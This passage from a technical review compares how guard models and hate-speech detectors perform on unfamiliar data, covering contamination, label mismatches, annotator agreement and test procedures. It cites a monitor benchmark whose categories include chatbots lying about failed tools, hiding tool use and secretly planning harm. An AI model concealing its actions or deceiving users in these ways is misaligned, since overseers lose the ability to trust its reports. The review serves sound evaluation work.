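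| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% | 8% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 48–49% | 22–30% | 6% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 48–49% | 19–26% | 10% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% | 4% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% | 34% |
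| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% | 3% |

Qwen3Guard's detection rate fell by more than half on the new prompts. The change in class mix contributed little to its loss of accuracy, because the model had been about equally accurate on harmful and harmless public prompts.

LlamaGuard-3-8B, by contrast, misses most harmful prompts but rarely flags harmless ones, so its accuracy falls when harmful prompts make up more of the test. If it had kept its overall rates of 21.8% detection and 2.7% false alarms on both groups, its accuracy would still have dropped from 50.8% to 27.0%. The change in class mix therefore explains about 24 points of the 26-point drop.

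Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had a small drop mainly because it already did poorly on the public prompts, where it caught only half of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged a third of the harmless ones. Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B caught a similar share of the new harmful prompts with about a third as many false alarms, so a developer who chose the model with the smallest drop would pick the worse detector. Flagging every new prompt would have given 93% accuracy, far higher than any of the nine models achieved.

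Young also ran five of the models with seven prompt templates and suggests that stable results across templates may indicate good generalisation. Qwen3Guard is a counterexample, because its accuracy varied by only one point between templates, yet it had the largest drop on new prompts.

### Limits of the new prompts

With only 145 new prompts, the margin of error for accuracy is about eight percentage points. Young acknowledges that the prompts may over-represent attack styles the author expected to succeed. Only 10 of them are harmless, so the test provides almost no evidence about false alarms on new material. It also records verdicts instead of scores, so its results can't distinguish a ranking failure from a threshold failure.

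Some of the labels are debatable. One prompt labelled harmful is a request for a late refund because of a death in the family, and another is a question about how an organisation would detect a disinformation campaign. A guard model that lets these through may simply follow a different policy.

Young counts a response without a clear verdict as an error. By this standard, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B got half of the harmful prompts wrong, but it explicitly allowed only 12.5% of all harmful prompts. In some of the remaining errors, it answered the prompt as a chatbot would. An operator who blocks every prompt without a clear "safe" verdict would see a much higher detection rate.

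The paper's counts also contain a mistake. The five sources add up to 1,545 prompts, 610 of them harmless, but the stated totals are 1,445 and 510. Those totals are probably right, because 935 harmful and 510 harmless prompts reproduce the published overall accuracies.

### Had the models seen the public prompts before?

Young suggests training-data contamination as one possible cause of the drop, but doesn't claim to have proved it. A model is contaminated if its training data included test prompts or close copies of them, so that a good score partly reflects memory. The new prompts differ from the public ones in style as well as novelty, and either difference could have lowered the scores. Separating the two effects would require new prompts that closely match the public ones in style.

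*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* reports that its model's training data contained at least 21.3% of the test prompts from Aegis-2.0, a public safety dataset, and 3.2% of those from ToxicChat. The model caught 99.9% of attacks in a Russian prompt-injection test, more than any of the 14 models it was compared with, but at least 27.1% of that test overlapped with its training data.

The same team flagged NVIDIA's guard model Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Safety-Guard-8B-v3 because its training data came partly from Aegis-2.0. Its F1 on Aegis-2.0 prompts was 0.87, the highest of the 15 models, but four others scored 0.86. The overlap may have helped it very little, or the others may have benefited in a similar way.

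*GuardNet* (2026) reports a more extreme contrast for protectai-v2, a prompt-injection detector. Its F1 was 1.000 on a test that overlapped with public data and 0.000 on 200 JailbreakBench prompts. *GuardNet* attributes this to memorisation. Another explanation is that JailbreakBench's harmful prompts are mostly open requests for harmful content, which a prompt-injection detector isn't built to flag.

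Memorisation alone doesn't explain Qwen3Guard's good results elsewhere. The *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* team also tested released models on Russian prompts that it has not published. Some were plain, and others were disguised by changes such as swapped characters or a different alphabet. The team applied the disguises to both harmful and harmless prompts. These are the results for seven models, including several newer than those in Young's test:

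| Guard model | Plain: harmful missed | Plain: false alarms | Disguised: harmful missed | Disguised: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 8% | 3% | 15% | 5% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B | 10% | 3% | 21% | 3% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Content-Safety | 10% | 9% | 16% | 11% |
| SingGuard-2B | 12% | 1% | 24% | 4% |
| Shieldstral-1.0-3B | 13% | 4% | 24% | 8% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 38% | 7% | 16% | 24% |
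| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 43% | 2% | 38% | 8% |

Qwen3Guard caught 92% of the plain harmful prompts, so it can handle unpublished prompts in another language. Its low score on Young's prompts is therefore more likely to come from their unusual framing or debatable labels than from novelty alone. Llama Guard 4 missed fewer harmful prompts when they were disguised but wrongly flagged many more harmless ones, which suggests that it reacts to the disguise itself.

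These are single runs by a competing developer, which also used the test set while building its own model. That gives its model an advantage but shouldn't affect the comparison between the other models much.

### Familiar and unfamiliar sources

Zizzo and colleagues know what their own detectors trained on, so the table below compares their fine-tuned BERT, DeBERTa and GPT-2 on the 18 familiar datasets and the nine unfamiliar ones. Each test set contained up to 2,000 prompts per dataset. The table also includes two released guard models, which are not known to have trained on either group of datasets. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published precision, detection rates and class sizes.

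| Detector | Detection rate, familiar to unfamiliar | False-alarm rate | AUROC | F1, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91.7% to 74.7% | 0.5% to 3.1% | 0.994 to 0.945 | 0.94 to 0.58 |
| DeBERTa | 96.3% to 91.0% | 0.4% to 2.9% | 0.996 to 0.976 | 0.97 to 0.67 |
| GPT-2 | 85.9% to 75.5% | 0.3% to 1.2% | 0.994 to 0.969 | 0.92 to 0.72 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 73.3% to 49.7% | 0.8% to 2.2% | – | 0.83 to 0.47 |
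| Granite Guardian 3.0 | 91.6% to 94.4% | 1.9% to 5.2% | – | 0.91 to 0.56 |

DeBERTa's detection rate and AUROC held up well, but its false-alarm rate rose sevenfold. Llama Guard 2's detection rate fell by a third, but its accuracy rose from 95.0% to 96.1% because harmful prompts were much rarer in the second set.

Granite Guardian's F1 fell by 0.35 even though it caught a larger share of the harmful prompts. If its detection and false-alarm rates had stayed the same, the lower prevalence of harmful prompts would have reduced F1 to about 0.76. The rest of the drop came from a higher false-alarm rate.

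Zizzo and colleagues didn't train Llama Guard 2 on either set of prompts, yet its detection rate fell further than BERT's. The unfamiliar set, which draws about half of its malicious prompts from ToxicChat, may be harder in general or fit guard models' definitions of harm less well, so unfamiliarity may not explain all of BERT's drop.

The paper's row for Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety is probably wrong. The results are identical on both sets, with 98.3% accuracy and a 58.5% detection rate, but missing that many harmful prompts on the familiar set would limit accuracy to 93.3%.

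### Guard models trained for the test

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* that new test sets for released guard models quickly go out of date, because developers add the kinds of failure they test to the next round of training. Feng and colleagues instead trained their own guard models on about 85,000 conversations, leaving out several known kinds of failure. Their benchmark, MOOD, tests the models on seven of these.

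They set each threshold to flag 1% of familiar harmless conversations. These are the detection rates for a guard model built on Gemma 2 9B:

| Test set | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Harmful conversations like those in training | 90.8% |
| The chatbot tries to control the user | 82.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% |
| The chatbot secretly plans to cause harm | 37.1% |
| The chatbot hides its use of tools | 2.8% |
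| The chatbot lies about missing or failed tools | 0.6% |
| Insecure program code | 0.0% |

The paper's average of 38.8% includes the familiar conversations. Over the seven unfamiliar sets alone, the average is 31.3%. Larger models did somewhat better. Among guard models built on Qwen2.5, the average over those seven sets was 21.5% with 1.5 billion parameters and 28.5% with 32 billion.

Only the jailbreak set closely resembles the harmful prompts in the other tests. The remaining sets concern the chatbot's own behaviour, and the guard model's training labels did not include insecure code as a safety problem. A score of zero on those sets shows the limits of its training, but is a poor measure of how often a guard model misses a dangerous request.

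Released guard models also learn from more varied data. To imitate this, Feng and colleagues added six of the unfamiliar sets to the training data and tested on the seventh. Detection rose from 37% to 82% for secret planning, from 3% to 41% for hidden tool use, and from 46% to 61% for jailbreaks, but reached only 2% for insecure code. Some of these gains came from similarities between the sets, such as the two about tools. More varied data doesn't help with every new kind of failure, and Feng and colleagues propose adding a second detector that flags unusual conversations.

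False alarms are harder to judge because the only unfamiliar harmless conversations in MOOD are Swahili translations. The guard model flagged none of them. Harmless conversations with tool calls or code would more closely match the sets it failed on.

### Guard models and general models on the same items

An operator could also ask a general language model whether a prompt is harmful. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared six general models with four guard models on about 200 items from each of several public benchmarks. Half of the items were harmful, so class imbalance could not distort the comparison.

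| Model | False-alarm rate | Harmful items missed | Balanced accuracy (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 88.0% |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 82.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 80.4% |
| General models, average | 32.9% | 18.2% | 74.5% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 73.0% |

ShieldGemma and the average general model are almost equally accurate but make opposite mistakes. ShieldGemma misses half of the harmful items, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm.

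All four guard models raised fewer false alarms than the average general model, but that average depends heavily on Llama-3.1-8B, which flagged 82% of harmless items. Without it, the average false-alarm rate would be about 23%. The largest general model, Qwen2.5-32B, flagged 20% of harmless items and missed 9% of harmful ones on the same benchmarks. Its balanced accuracy was about 86%, higher than that of every guard model except WildGuard.

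WildGuard's lead also calls for some caution. Hu notes that WildGuard and Aegis were trained on data that overlaps with the benchmarks of the same names. All four guard models date from 2024, so the comparison doesn't show how newer ones would perform.

### How the headline metric changes the ranking

Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, ranked 14 guard models by detection rate on 79,331 texts from four public datasets. They argue that missing harmful content is worse than flagging harmless content. The 4B version of Qwen3Guard came first with 84.0%. Llama Guard 4 caught 33.3%, and gpt-oss-safeguard, a 20-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, caught 24.9%.

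The published precision implies that Qwen3Guard also flagged 46% of the harmless texts, compared with 11% for Llama Guard 4 and 7% for gpt-oss-safeguard. A ranking by detection rate doesn't count these false positives, so a rule that flags every text would come first.

Qwen3Guard's first place also depends on its middle label, "controversial", which Harsh and colleagues counted as harmful. If they had counted that label as harmless, Qwen3Guard's detection rate would have been 46.8% and its false-alarm rate about 7%. It would have ranked tenth, still ahead of Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard.

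All the harmless texts come from one dataset, RealToxicityPrompts, whose labels are based on scores from another detector, Perspective API. The result for gpt-oss-safeguard is especially hard to interpret. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* describes a model trained to apply whatever policy the user supplies, so a different policy could give a different detection rate.

Accuracy can hide an even more complete failure. *StepGuard* (2026) tested Qwen3Guard-8B on records of actions taken by AI agents, which are very different from ordinary prompts. On one benchmark, the model had 53.2% accuracy but an F1 of only 7.3%. If that F1 is for harmful records, the model correctly flagged fewer than 2% of all records as harmful.

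Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* covers many current models, including Granite Guardian 4.1 and Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety. NVIDIA, which makes the Nemotron models, was a partner in the project. The benchmark averages F1 on WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest for its headline score, and reports detection and false alarms separately. All three test sets were public by 2024, so high scores on them can't show how well the newest models handle unfamiliar prompts.

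| Study | Headline measure | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Young | Accuracy, and its drop on new prompts | Class mix changes, and only 10 new prompts are harmless |
| Zizzo and colleagues | Several, including F1 and AUROC | No AUROC for the released guard models in the table above |
| *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* | A combined score over 19 groups of tests | Seven groups have no harmless examples |
| Feng and colleagues | Detection rate at 1% false alarms | Few kinds of unfamiliar harmless conversation |
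| Hu | False alarms and misses, side by side | No separate test on unpublished prompts |
| Harsh and colleagues | Detection rate | False alarms don't affect the ranking |
| Artificial Analysis | Average F1 on three public test sets | Possible overlap with training data |

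## When is a drop between datasets not the classifier's fault?

A drop is not the classifier's fault if the new dataset uses a different labelling policy, if its labels are wrong, or if the score on familiar data was inflated. Most of the evidence comes from hate-speech detection, where researchers have tested detectors on one another's datasets since 2018.

### Hate-speech detectors on unfamiliar datasets

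In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) rebuilt published hate-speech detectors and tested six of them on four datasets. Each detector was trained on one of the four. Macro F1 was 0.70 to 0.86 on held-out data from that dataset, but 0.11 to 0.51 on the other three.

| Test set | Positive class | Share positive | Macro F1, trained on another dataset | Macro F1, trained on this dataset | Macro F1, flagging nothing (calculated) |
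|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | Personal attacks | 12% | 0.11–0.23 | 0.85–0.87 | 0.47 |
| Davidson tweets | Hate speech, but not other offensive language | 6% | 0.28–0.48 | 0.63–0.70 | 0.49 |
| Waseem and Hovy tweets | Racism or sexism | 32% | 0.48–0.50 | 0.78–0.83 | 0.41 |
| Zhang tweets | Hate towards refugees and Muslims | 17% | 0.24–0.51 | 0.79–0.85 | 0.45 |

Twelve of the 18 cross-dataset scores are no better than a detector would get by flagging nothing. But every type of detector did much better after retraining on examples from the target dataset. Gröndahl and colleagues concluded that the data and labelling criteria matter more than the detector's design.

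These detectors predate today's language models. Yin and Zubiaga (2021) reviewed later work in *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*. Older neural networks lost at least 30 points of macro F1 on new datasets, while BERT lost 2 to 30. The drop depended heavily on the pairing of training and test datasets. In one study, models trained on any of three similar datasets scored above 70 F1 on the other two, but scores were about 60 or lower when either the training or the test data came from outside the group.

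Even two datasets on the same subject can differ a lot. In *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023) trained BERTweet, a language model for tweets, on a sexism dataset called CMS. The model scored 87% macro F1 on CMS but 52% on AYR, which consists mostly of sexist and harmless tweets. A classifier that flagged nothing would score 43% on AYR.

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Tisha, Tabassum and colleagues (2026) trained a model called BanglaBERT on about 120,000 Bangla posts. Its accuracy was 91.4% on held-out posts but 75.3% on about 200 new ones. It scored 88.2% on explicit hate but only 63.4% on implicit hate such as sarcasm, which made up 30% of the new posts.

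Labels may also explain part of that drop. Tisha and colleagues define hate speech as an attack on people for characteristics such as race or religion, but some labels don't seem to fit that definition. One of the training datasets includes a line about a travel warning for British visitors to Bangladesh, labelled as hate speech. In the new posts, calling someone "a great patriot" with a laughing emoji is labelled as implicit hate.

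### What counts as harmful?

Datasets use several overlapping terms for harmful text:

- **Hateful** text attacks people because of their group identity, such as their religion or ethnicity.
- **Offensive** text also includes swearing and insults that have nothing to do with group identity.
- **Toxic** text, as Perspective API defines it, is rude enough to drive people out of a discussion. When Gröndahl and colleagues added a swear word to "I love you", Perspective's score rose from 0.02 to 0.77.
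- **Policy-violating** text is whatever an operator forbids. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) notes that Llama Guard's own policy went from six categories in the first version to 13 in the third.

Datasets can use the same name for a label but define it differently. Under the Waseem and Hovy guidelines, a racial or sexist slur is enough to make a tweet hateful, while under the Davidson guidelines an offensive word alone is not enough. The dataset by Basile and colleagues covers only hatred of women and immigrants, so hatred of any other group gets the negative label. Yin and Zubiaga say that such differences create "essentially different tasks".

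Under one of Waseem and Hovy's rules, an ambiguous tweet on a relevant topic counts as hateful if its author has an offensive screen name. A detector that reads only the tweet cannot apply this rule.

Researchers create further differences when they reduce many categories to two. The Davidson dataset has 1,430 hateful tweets, 19,190 that are offensive but not hateful, and 4,163 ordinary ones. Gröndahl and colleagues counted the offensive tweets as harmless, so 6% of the dataset was positive. Antypas and Camacho-Collados left them out, which raised the positive share to 25%. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) counted them as hateful, which would raise it to 83%. That paper warns readers to keep the simplification in mind when comparing results across datasets.

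### A perfect detector with a macro F1 of 0.22

Suppose a detector is meant to flag all offensive tweets, including hateful ones, and does so without error. A developer tests it on the Davidson tweets with labels that count only hate speech as harmful.

| Tweets | Number | Detector's decision | Label in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 1,430 | Flag | Harmful |
| Offensive, not hateful | 19,190 | Flag | Harmless |
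| Ordinary | 4,163 | Let through | Harmless |

The detector's macro F1 and AUROC are both 1 under its own policy. It has 19,190 false alarms under the test labels, which give an F1 of 0.13 for the harmful class and 0.30 for the harmless class, so macro F1 is 0.22.

AUROC falls as well. Every hateful tweet scores above every ordinary one, but the detector has no reason to score hateful tweets above other offensive ones. If half of those pairs are in the right order:

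AUROC = (4,163 · 1 + 19,190 · ½) / 23,353 = 0.59

The detector ranks tweets correctly under its own policy, even though the drop looks like a ranking failure and a new threshold would not fix it. If the detector happened to score hateful tweets above other offensive ones, AUROC would be 1 and a higher threshold would fix the drop.

The opposite mismatch would also produce a macro F1 of 0.22. If a detector flagged only hate speech but the labels counted all offensive tweets as harmful, its errors would be misses instead of false alarms.

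Gröndahl and colleagues tested five detectors trained on other datasets on the Davidson tweets, and all five scored above 0.22. Their low scores therefore don't show whether they were poor detectors or followed a broader definition. Four detectors trained on other datasets flagged 60% to 77% of the tweets that were offensive but not hateful, which is some evidence for the broader definition. The Zhang-trained detector flagged only 11%, but mainly because over 40% of the words in a typical tweet were missing from its vocabulary and it treated unknown words as a sign of harmless text.

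Differing definitions can't explain the Wikipedia results as easily. Three of the detectors scored only 0.11 to 0.14 there. If the test set had the same class mix as the full dataset, they must have flagged at least four-fifths of the ordinary comments. A broader definition of harm would not normally cover most ordinary Wikipedia discussion, so the classifiers are probably at fault.

### The same tweets with new labels

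Relabeling the same texts measures the effect of labels more directly. Samory, Sen and colleagues (2020) did this in *"Call me sexist, but..."*, the source of the CMS dataset. They wrote a definition of sexism based on psychological questionnaires, and five trained annotators applied it to each tweet. A tweet counted as sexist if at least three annotators labeled it sexist.

Of 678 tweets that Waseem and Hovy had labelled sexist, only 278 (41%) were sexist under the new definition. Of 678 that they had labelled neither sexist nor racist, eight were sexist under it. Samory and colleagues conclude that the original labels were mostly wrong. But some of the difference comes from the change in definition, because many of the rejected tweets were hostile without being sexist, such as a wish that a bus would hit someone.

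A detector that followed the new definition perfectly would catch 41% of the tweets with the original "sexist" label and wrongly flag 1.2% of the others. Its macro F1 on this sample would be 0.67.

This helps explain BERTweet's drop from 87% to 52%. CMS includes the relabelled tweets, while AYR extends the Waseem and Hovy dataset. If AYR's labels differ from the new definition to the same degree, a classifier that followed that definition perfectly would score about 74% on AYR. Label differences could then account for much of the drop, but probably not all of it. The estimate is rough, partly because Antypas and Camacho-Collados generally required only two annotators to agree on a label.

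### Disagreement and wrong labels

People who share a policy can still disagree about how to apply it. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators each flag 10% of posts and agree on 90% of all posts. By chance they would agree on 0.1 · 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.9, or 82%, so κ is only (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

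Agreement between annotators varies widely. Tisha and colleagues report a κ of 0.81 for their new posts, but Yin and Zubiaga describe a study in which κ was 0.11. Annotators in that study sorted tweets into categories that included explicit and implicit white supremacism, and they disagreed mainly about whether tweets were implicit or neutral. Detailed guidelines don't always help. *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020) cites a project that had them, and its annotators still often disagreed about which tweets were aggressive or offensive. Awal, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *On Analyzing Annotation Consistency in Online Abusive Behavior Datasets*, found many inconsistent labels in three popular datasets, especially between similar categories such as "abusive" and "hateful".

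A small number of wrong labels can greatly lower the best possible score. Suppose a test set has 50 harmful and 950 harmless prompts, and annotators mislabel a random 2% of each. One harmful prompt gets the label "harmless", and 19 harmless ones get the label "harmful". A perfect detector would have a macro F1 of 0.91 and an AUROC of about 0.86. If half the prompts were harmful, both scores would be 0.98.

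AUROC normally doesn't depend on prevalence, but label errors damage it more when harmful prompts are rare. A few harmless prompts mislabelled as harmful then make up a large part of the "harmful" class, in this case 19 of 68.

### When the familiar score is too high

A drop can also look too large because the starting score was inflated. Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, examined two detectors with reported F1 scores above 90% on the Waseem and Hovy tweets. These are their macro F1 scores when they repeated and corrected the tests:

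| Test | Agrawal and Awekar's detector | Badjatiya and colleagues' detector |
|---|---|---|
| Original procedure | 94.5% | 93.1% |
| Corrected procedure | 79.6% | 73.1% |
| No authors shared between training and test data | 34.9% | 43.9% |
| New dataset (SemEval 2019) | 47.2% | 47.5% |

Before splitting the data, Agrawal and Awekar copied the hateful tweets so that each appeared three times. If 85% of the data goes into training, a hateful tweet in the test set has a 98% chance (1 − 0.15²) of having a copy in the training data. Arango and colleagues use 38%, but that is the chance that a tweet's three copies end up on both sides of the split. Badjatiya and colleagues' mistake was to use the whole labelled dataset, including the test tweets, to learn the numbers that represent each word.

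About 15 points of the 47-point drop from the original 94.5% to 47.2% on SemEval come from the copied tweets. For the other detector, the faulty procedure accounts for 20 of 46 points. These splits are approximate, because the first two rows of the table use three classes and the others use two.

Even with the corrected procedure, a detector could still do well on this dataset by recognising the writing of two users, who wrote 65% of the hateful tweets. Arango and colleagues calculate that identifying only these two users would give a macro F1 of 87%.

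A detector's score on its own dataset is inflated when the same authors appear in the training and test data, but training on so few people's writing also makes the detector worse. Arango and colleagues limited each author to 250 tweets per class and added hateful tweets from the Davidson dataset. Although the new training set was half the size of the original, F1 for the hateful class on SemEval rose from about 21% to 53% for one detector and from 22% to 62% for the other.

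Overlap between training and test data can also hide a drop. *LLMs and Finetuning* (Nasir, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) reports F1 scores of 0.95 to 1.0 across nine hate-speech datasets. But the fine-tuned language models had trained on 1,000 examples from each dataset, so testing them on those datasets is not an out-of-distribution test. The researchers also suspect that some of the datasets were in the models' original training data, the same problem that makes public tests of guard models hard to interpret.

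### How to find the cause

A developer can check whether the labels caused the drop by having annotators relabel a random sample of the new dataset under the detector's policy, without seeing the old labels or the detector's decisions. The developer then scores the detector against both sets of labels. If the score recovers under the new labels, the old labels caused the drop. If it stays low, the classifier is probably at fault.

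The sample has to include prompts that the detector seemed to classify correctly, because rechecking only its apparent errors can raise its score but never lower it. *CourtGuard* (2026) relabelled parts of several safety benchmarks, focusing on labels that contradicted its own policy. This approach is good for finding mismatches, but it can't show how common they are. *CourtGuard* also notes that a changed label doesn't mean the original was wrong.

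Relabelling is possible on a large scale. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) relabelled 32,460 examples from nine safety datasets, including ToxicChat and BeaverTails, using one list of 15 categories. Several language models checked the labels, and people settled the difficult cases. But if a detector makes the same mistakes as the models that check the labels, its score will be too high.

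One check is to have the same annotators label samples of the familiar and new datasets under one policy. If they agree with one another equally well on both but often disagree with the new dataset's labels, that dataset probably follows a different policy or contains errors. If they agree less with one another on the new dataset, its texts are harder to judge, and a classifier's score will fall too. Published agreement figures are a poor substitute, because the agreement statistic κ depends on prevalence and about a third of hate-speech datasets don't report agreement.

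**Training a classifier on the new dataset** shows what score is attainable with its labels. In the tests by Gröndahl and colleagues, a logistic regression trained on Wikipedia comments scored 0.86 on Wikipedia and 0.37 on the Davidson tweets. The same type of classifier trained on the Davidson tweets scored 0.63. So about half of the 0.49 drop remains even when the classifier learns from the new labels, which suggests that the Davidson test is harder, noisier or more imbalanced. On the Zhang tweets, the Wikipedia classifier scored 0.24 and the retrained one 0.85, so difficulty explains almost none of that drop.

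A high score from a model trained on the new dataset doesn't show that the original classifier caused the drop, because a model can learn a different labeling policy as easily as a different writing style. It can also learn shortcuts, such as recognizing the two prolific authors in the Waseem and Hovy dataset.

When Antypas and Camacho-Collados trained BERTweet on all their datasets together, it scored 82.4% on CMS and 85.5% on AYR. Either the two sets of labels are more compatible than the drop to 52% suggests, or the model learned to recognise which dataset a tweet came from and applied that dataset's definition. Relabelling a sample of AYR under the CMS definition would help show which explanation is right.

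## How should a detector be tested and repaired before it is relied on?

A developer should test a detector on whole sources it never trained on, with a threshold fixed in advance. The developer can then choose a repair based on which measures fall. Because prompts keep changing, the detector also needs monitoring and retraining after launch.

### The test procedure

1. **Hold out whole sources.** Remove each test source from the training data, along with any source built in the same way, such as AdvBench if the test source is HarmBench. Delete any prompt that appears in both the training and the test data.
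2. **Use harmful and harmless prompts in every test source where possible.** If a source has only one class, add prompts of the other class with a similar length, format and language. Apply any translation or rewording to both classes.
3. **Freeze the threshold.** Choose it on validation data before scoring any test prompts, and also decide in advance how to count unclear outputs. *Beyond AUROC* used about 1,000 harmless ToxicChat prompts to set thresholds and a separate 500 to measure false alarms.
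4. **Report each source separately.** Give the prevalence, the detection and false-alarm rates at the frozen threshold, macro F1, AUROC, and the detection rate at a stated false-alarm rate such as 1%. This last figure uses a threshold refitted to the source's own harmless prompts, so comparing it with the frozen-threshold result shows what a new threshold could recover.
5. **Give an interval for every figure.**

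The table below is an invented example of such a report. The threshold flags 1% of familiar harmless prompts, and the scores follow bell curves of equal width.

| Source | Harmful / harmless | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Macro F1 | AUROC | Detection at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar sources | 1,000 / 1,000 | 72% | 1% | 0.85 | 0.98 | 72% |
| Customer traffic | 20 / 1,980 | 70% | 1% | 0.76 | 0.98 | 70% |
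| Long documents | 1,000 / 1,000 | 18% | 0% | 0.51 | 0.98 | 72% |
| New jailbreaks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 9% | 1% | 0.42 | 0.75 | 9% |

Macro F1 falls on all three new sources, but for different reasons. Harmful prompts are rare in the customer traffic, the threshold is too high for the long documents, and the detector ranks the new jailbreaks poorly. None of these tests measures how well the detector resists an attacker who adapts.

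### How many prompts are enough?

If a detector wrongly flags a share p of n harmless test prompts, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 · √(p · (1 − p) / n)

If a detector's measured false-alarm rate is 1% on 500 prompts, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 · √(0.01 · 0.99 / 500), or about 0.9 percentage points. With 10,000 prompts, it is about 0.2 points.

The formula is rough when there are few errors. For a rate of 1% on 500 prompts, a more exact calculation gives an interval of 0.3% to 2.3%. If the detector raises no false alarms on 500 prompts, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%.

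A threshold is also uncertain because it is set on a limited sample. Feng and colleagues set their 1% thresholds on 2,160 harmless conversations, so only about 22 conversations scored above each threshold. The true false-alarm rate could easily be 0.4 percentage points above or below 1% by chance.

A test set also needs enough harmful prompts to measure the detection rate precisely. With 100 harmful prompts, a measured rate of 80% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, which falls to 2.5 points with 1,000.

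### Intervals for macro F1 and AUROC

Macro F1 and AUROC have no equally simple formula for a confidence interval, so researchers often use the bootstrap. For a test set of 2,000 prompts, a program draws 2,000 prompts from it at random, returning each one before the next draw, so some prompts appear several times and others not at all. The program recalculates the metric on this sample, then repeats the process many times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. *Beyond AUROC* used 2,000 repetitions.

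The customer traffic in the example has only 20 harmful prompts, so a typical resample would contain between 11 and 29. Macro F1 would then vary partly because prevalence varies. Resampling the harmful and harmless prompts separately keeps the counts at 20 and 1,980, which is better for measuring how the detector performs at that prevalence.

The interval will still be wide. The detector caught 14 of the 20 harmful prompts, but it could easily have caught 10 or 18 of a different 20. That difference alone would move macro F1 from about 0.70 to about 0.81.

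Adding harmless prompts doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.90 and its scores for harmful and harmless prompts follow bell curves of equal width. With 20 harmful and 980 harmless prompts, the margin of error on the AUROC is about 0.07. Raising the number of harmless prompts to 9,980 leaves it at about 0.07, while using 200 harmful and 800 harmless prompts reduces it to about 0.02.

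The bootstrap can also make a result look more certain than it is. If all 20 harmful prompts score higher than every harmless one, AUROC is 1 in every resample, so the interval has zero width. A developer who gets this result should collect more harmful prompts before relying on it.

An interval for one source doesn't predict performance on another. The probe that caught 43% of HarmBench and 91% of AdvBench had margins of only a few points on each, far smaller than the 48-point difference between them. This is another reason to report results for each source as well as the average.

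### Matching the repair to the cause

**A change in prevalence** may need no repair. On the customer traffic, the detector makes errors at nearly the same rates as before, so an operator who only wants to keep the false-alarm rate at or below 1% can keep the threshold. An operator who cares about the share of flags that are correct may want a higher threshold.

If the scores are calibrated probabilities, the operator can reweight them for the new prevalence:

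new odds = old odds · [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)]

Suppose a developer trains a detector on data that is 47% harmful and runs it on traffic that is 7% harmful. A score of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1, which the formula reduces to about 0.76 to 1, or a probability of 43%. Like Platt scaling, the correction has the same effect on decisions as moving the threshold.

The operator can estimate the new prevalence without labels if the two error rates haven't changed:

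π_new = (share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The detector flags 34 of the 2,000 customer prompts, or 1.7%. With the 72% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate from familiar data, the formula correctly estimates a prevalence of 1.0%. Its estimate would be badly wrong on the long documents, because the detector's error rates are different there.

**A threshold failure** needs a new threshold, set on a labelled sample of real traffic. This would raise detection on the long documents from 18% to 72%. The gain may be smaller in practice. For the attention-based detector on WildJailbreak, a new threshold recovered only about a third of the lost F1.

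A reviewer needs to label only a small part of the sample. To allow 1% false alarms on 2,000 prompts that are nearly all harmless, the reviewer can label prompts from the highest score down until they have found 20 harmless ones, then set the new threshold just below the 20th one's score. With only 20 harmless prompts above the threshold, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 1.4%, so a larger sample is worth having if the limit is strict.

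Fixing **a ranking failure** requires new training data or a new model. Fomin tried seven general methods for making a detector less dependent on its training sources, and all seven left most of the gap, so these methods are not a reliable substitute. The new data should include harmless prompts in the same style as the harmful ones, or the detector may learn to recognize the style rather than the harm.

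When the threshold and the ranking may both be causing the drop, it makes sense to try a new threshold first, because that takes little work, and then see how much of the drop remains. After any repair, the developer needs to rerun the old tests and use fresh prompts for the new test, since the prompts used for the repair can no longer give a fair result.

### Retraining as jailbreaks change

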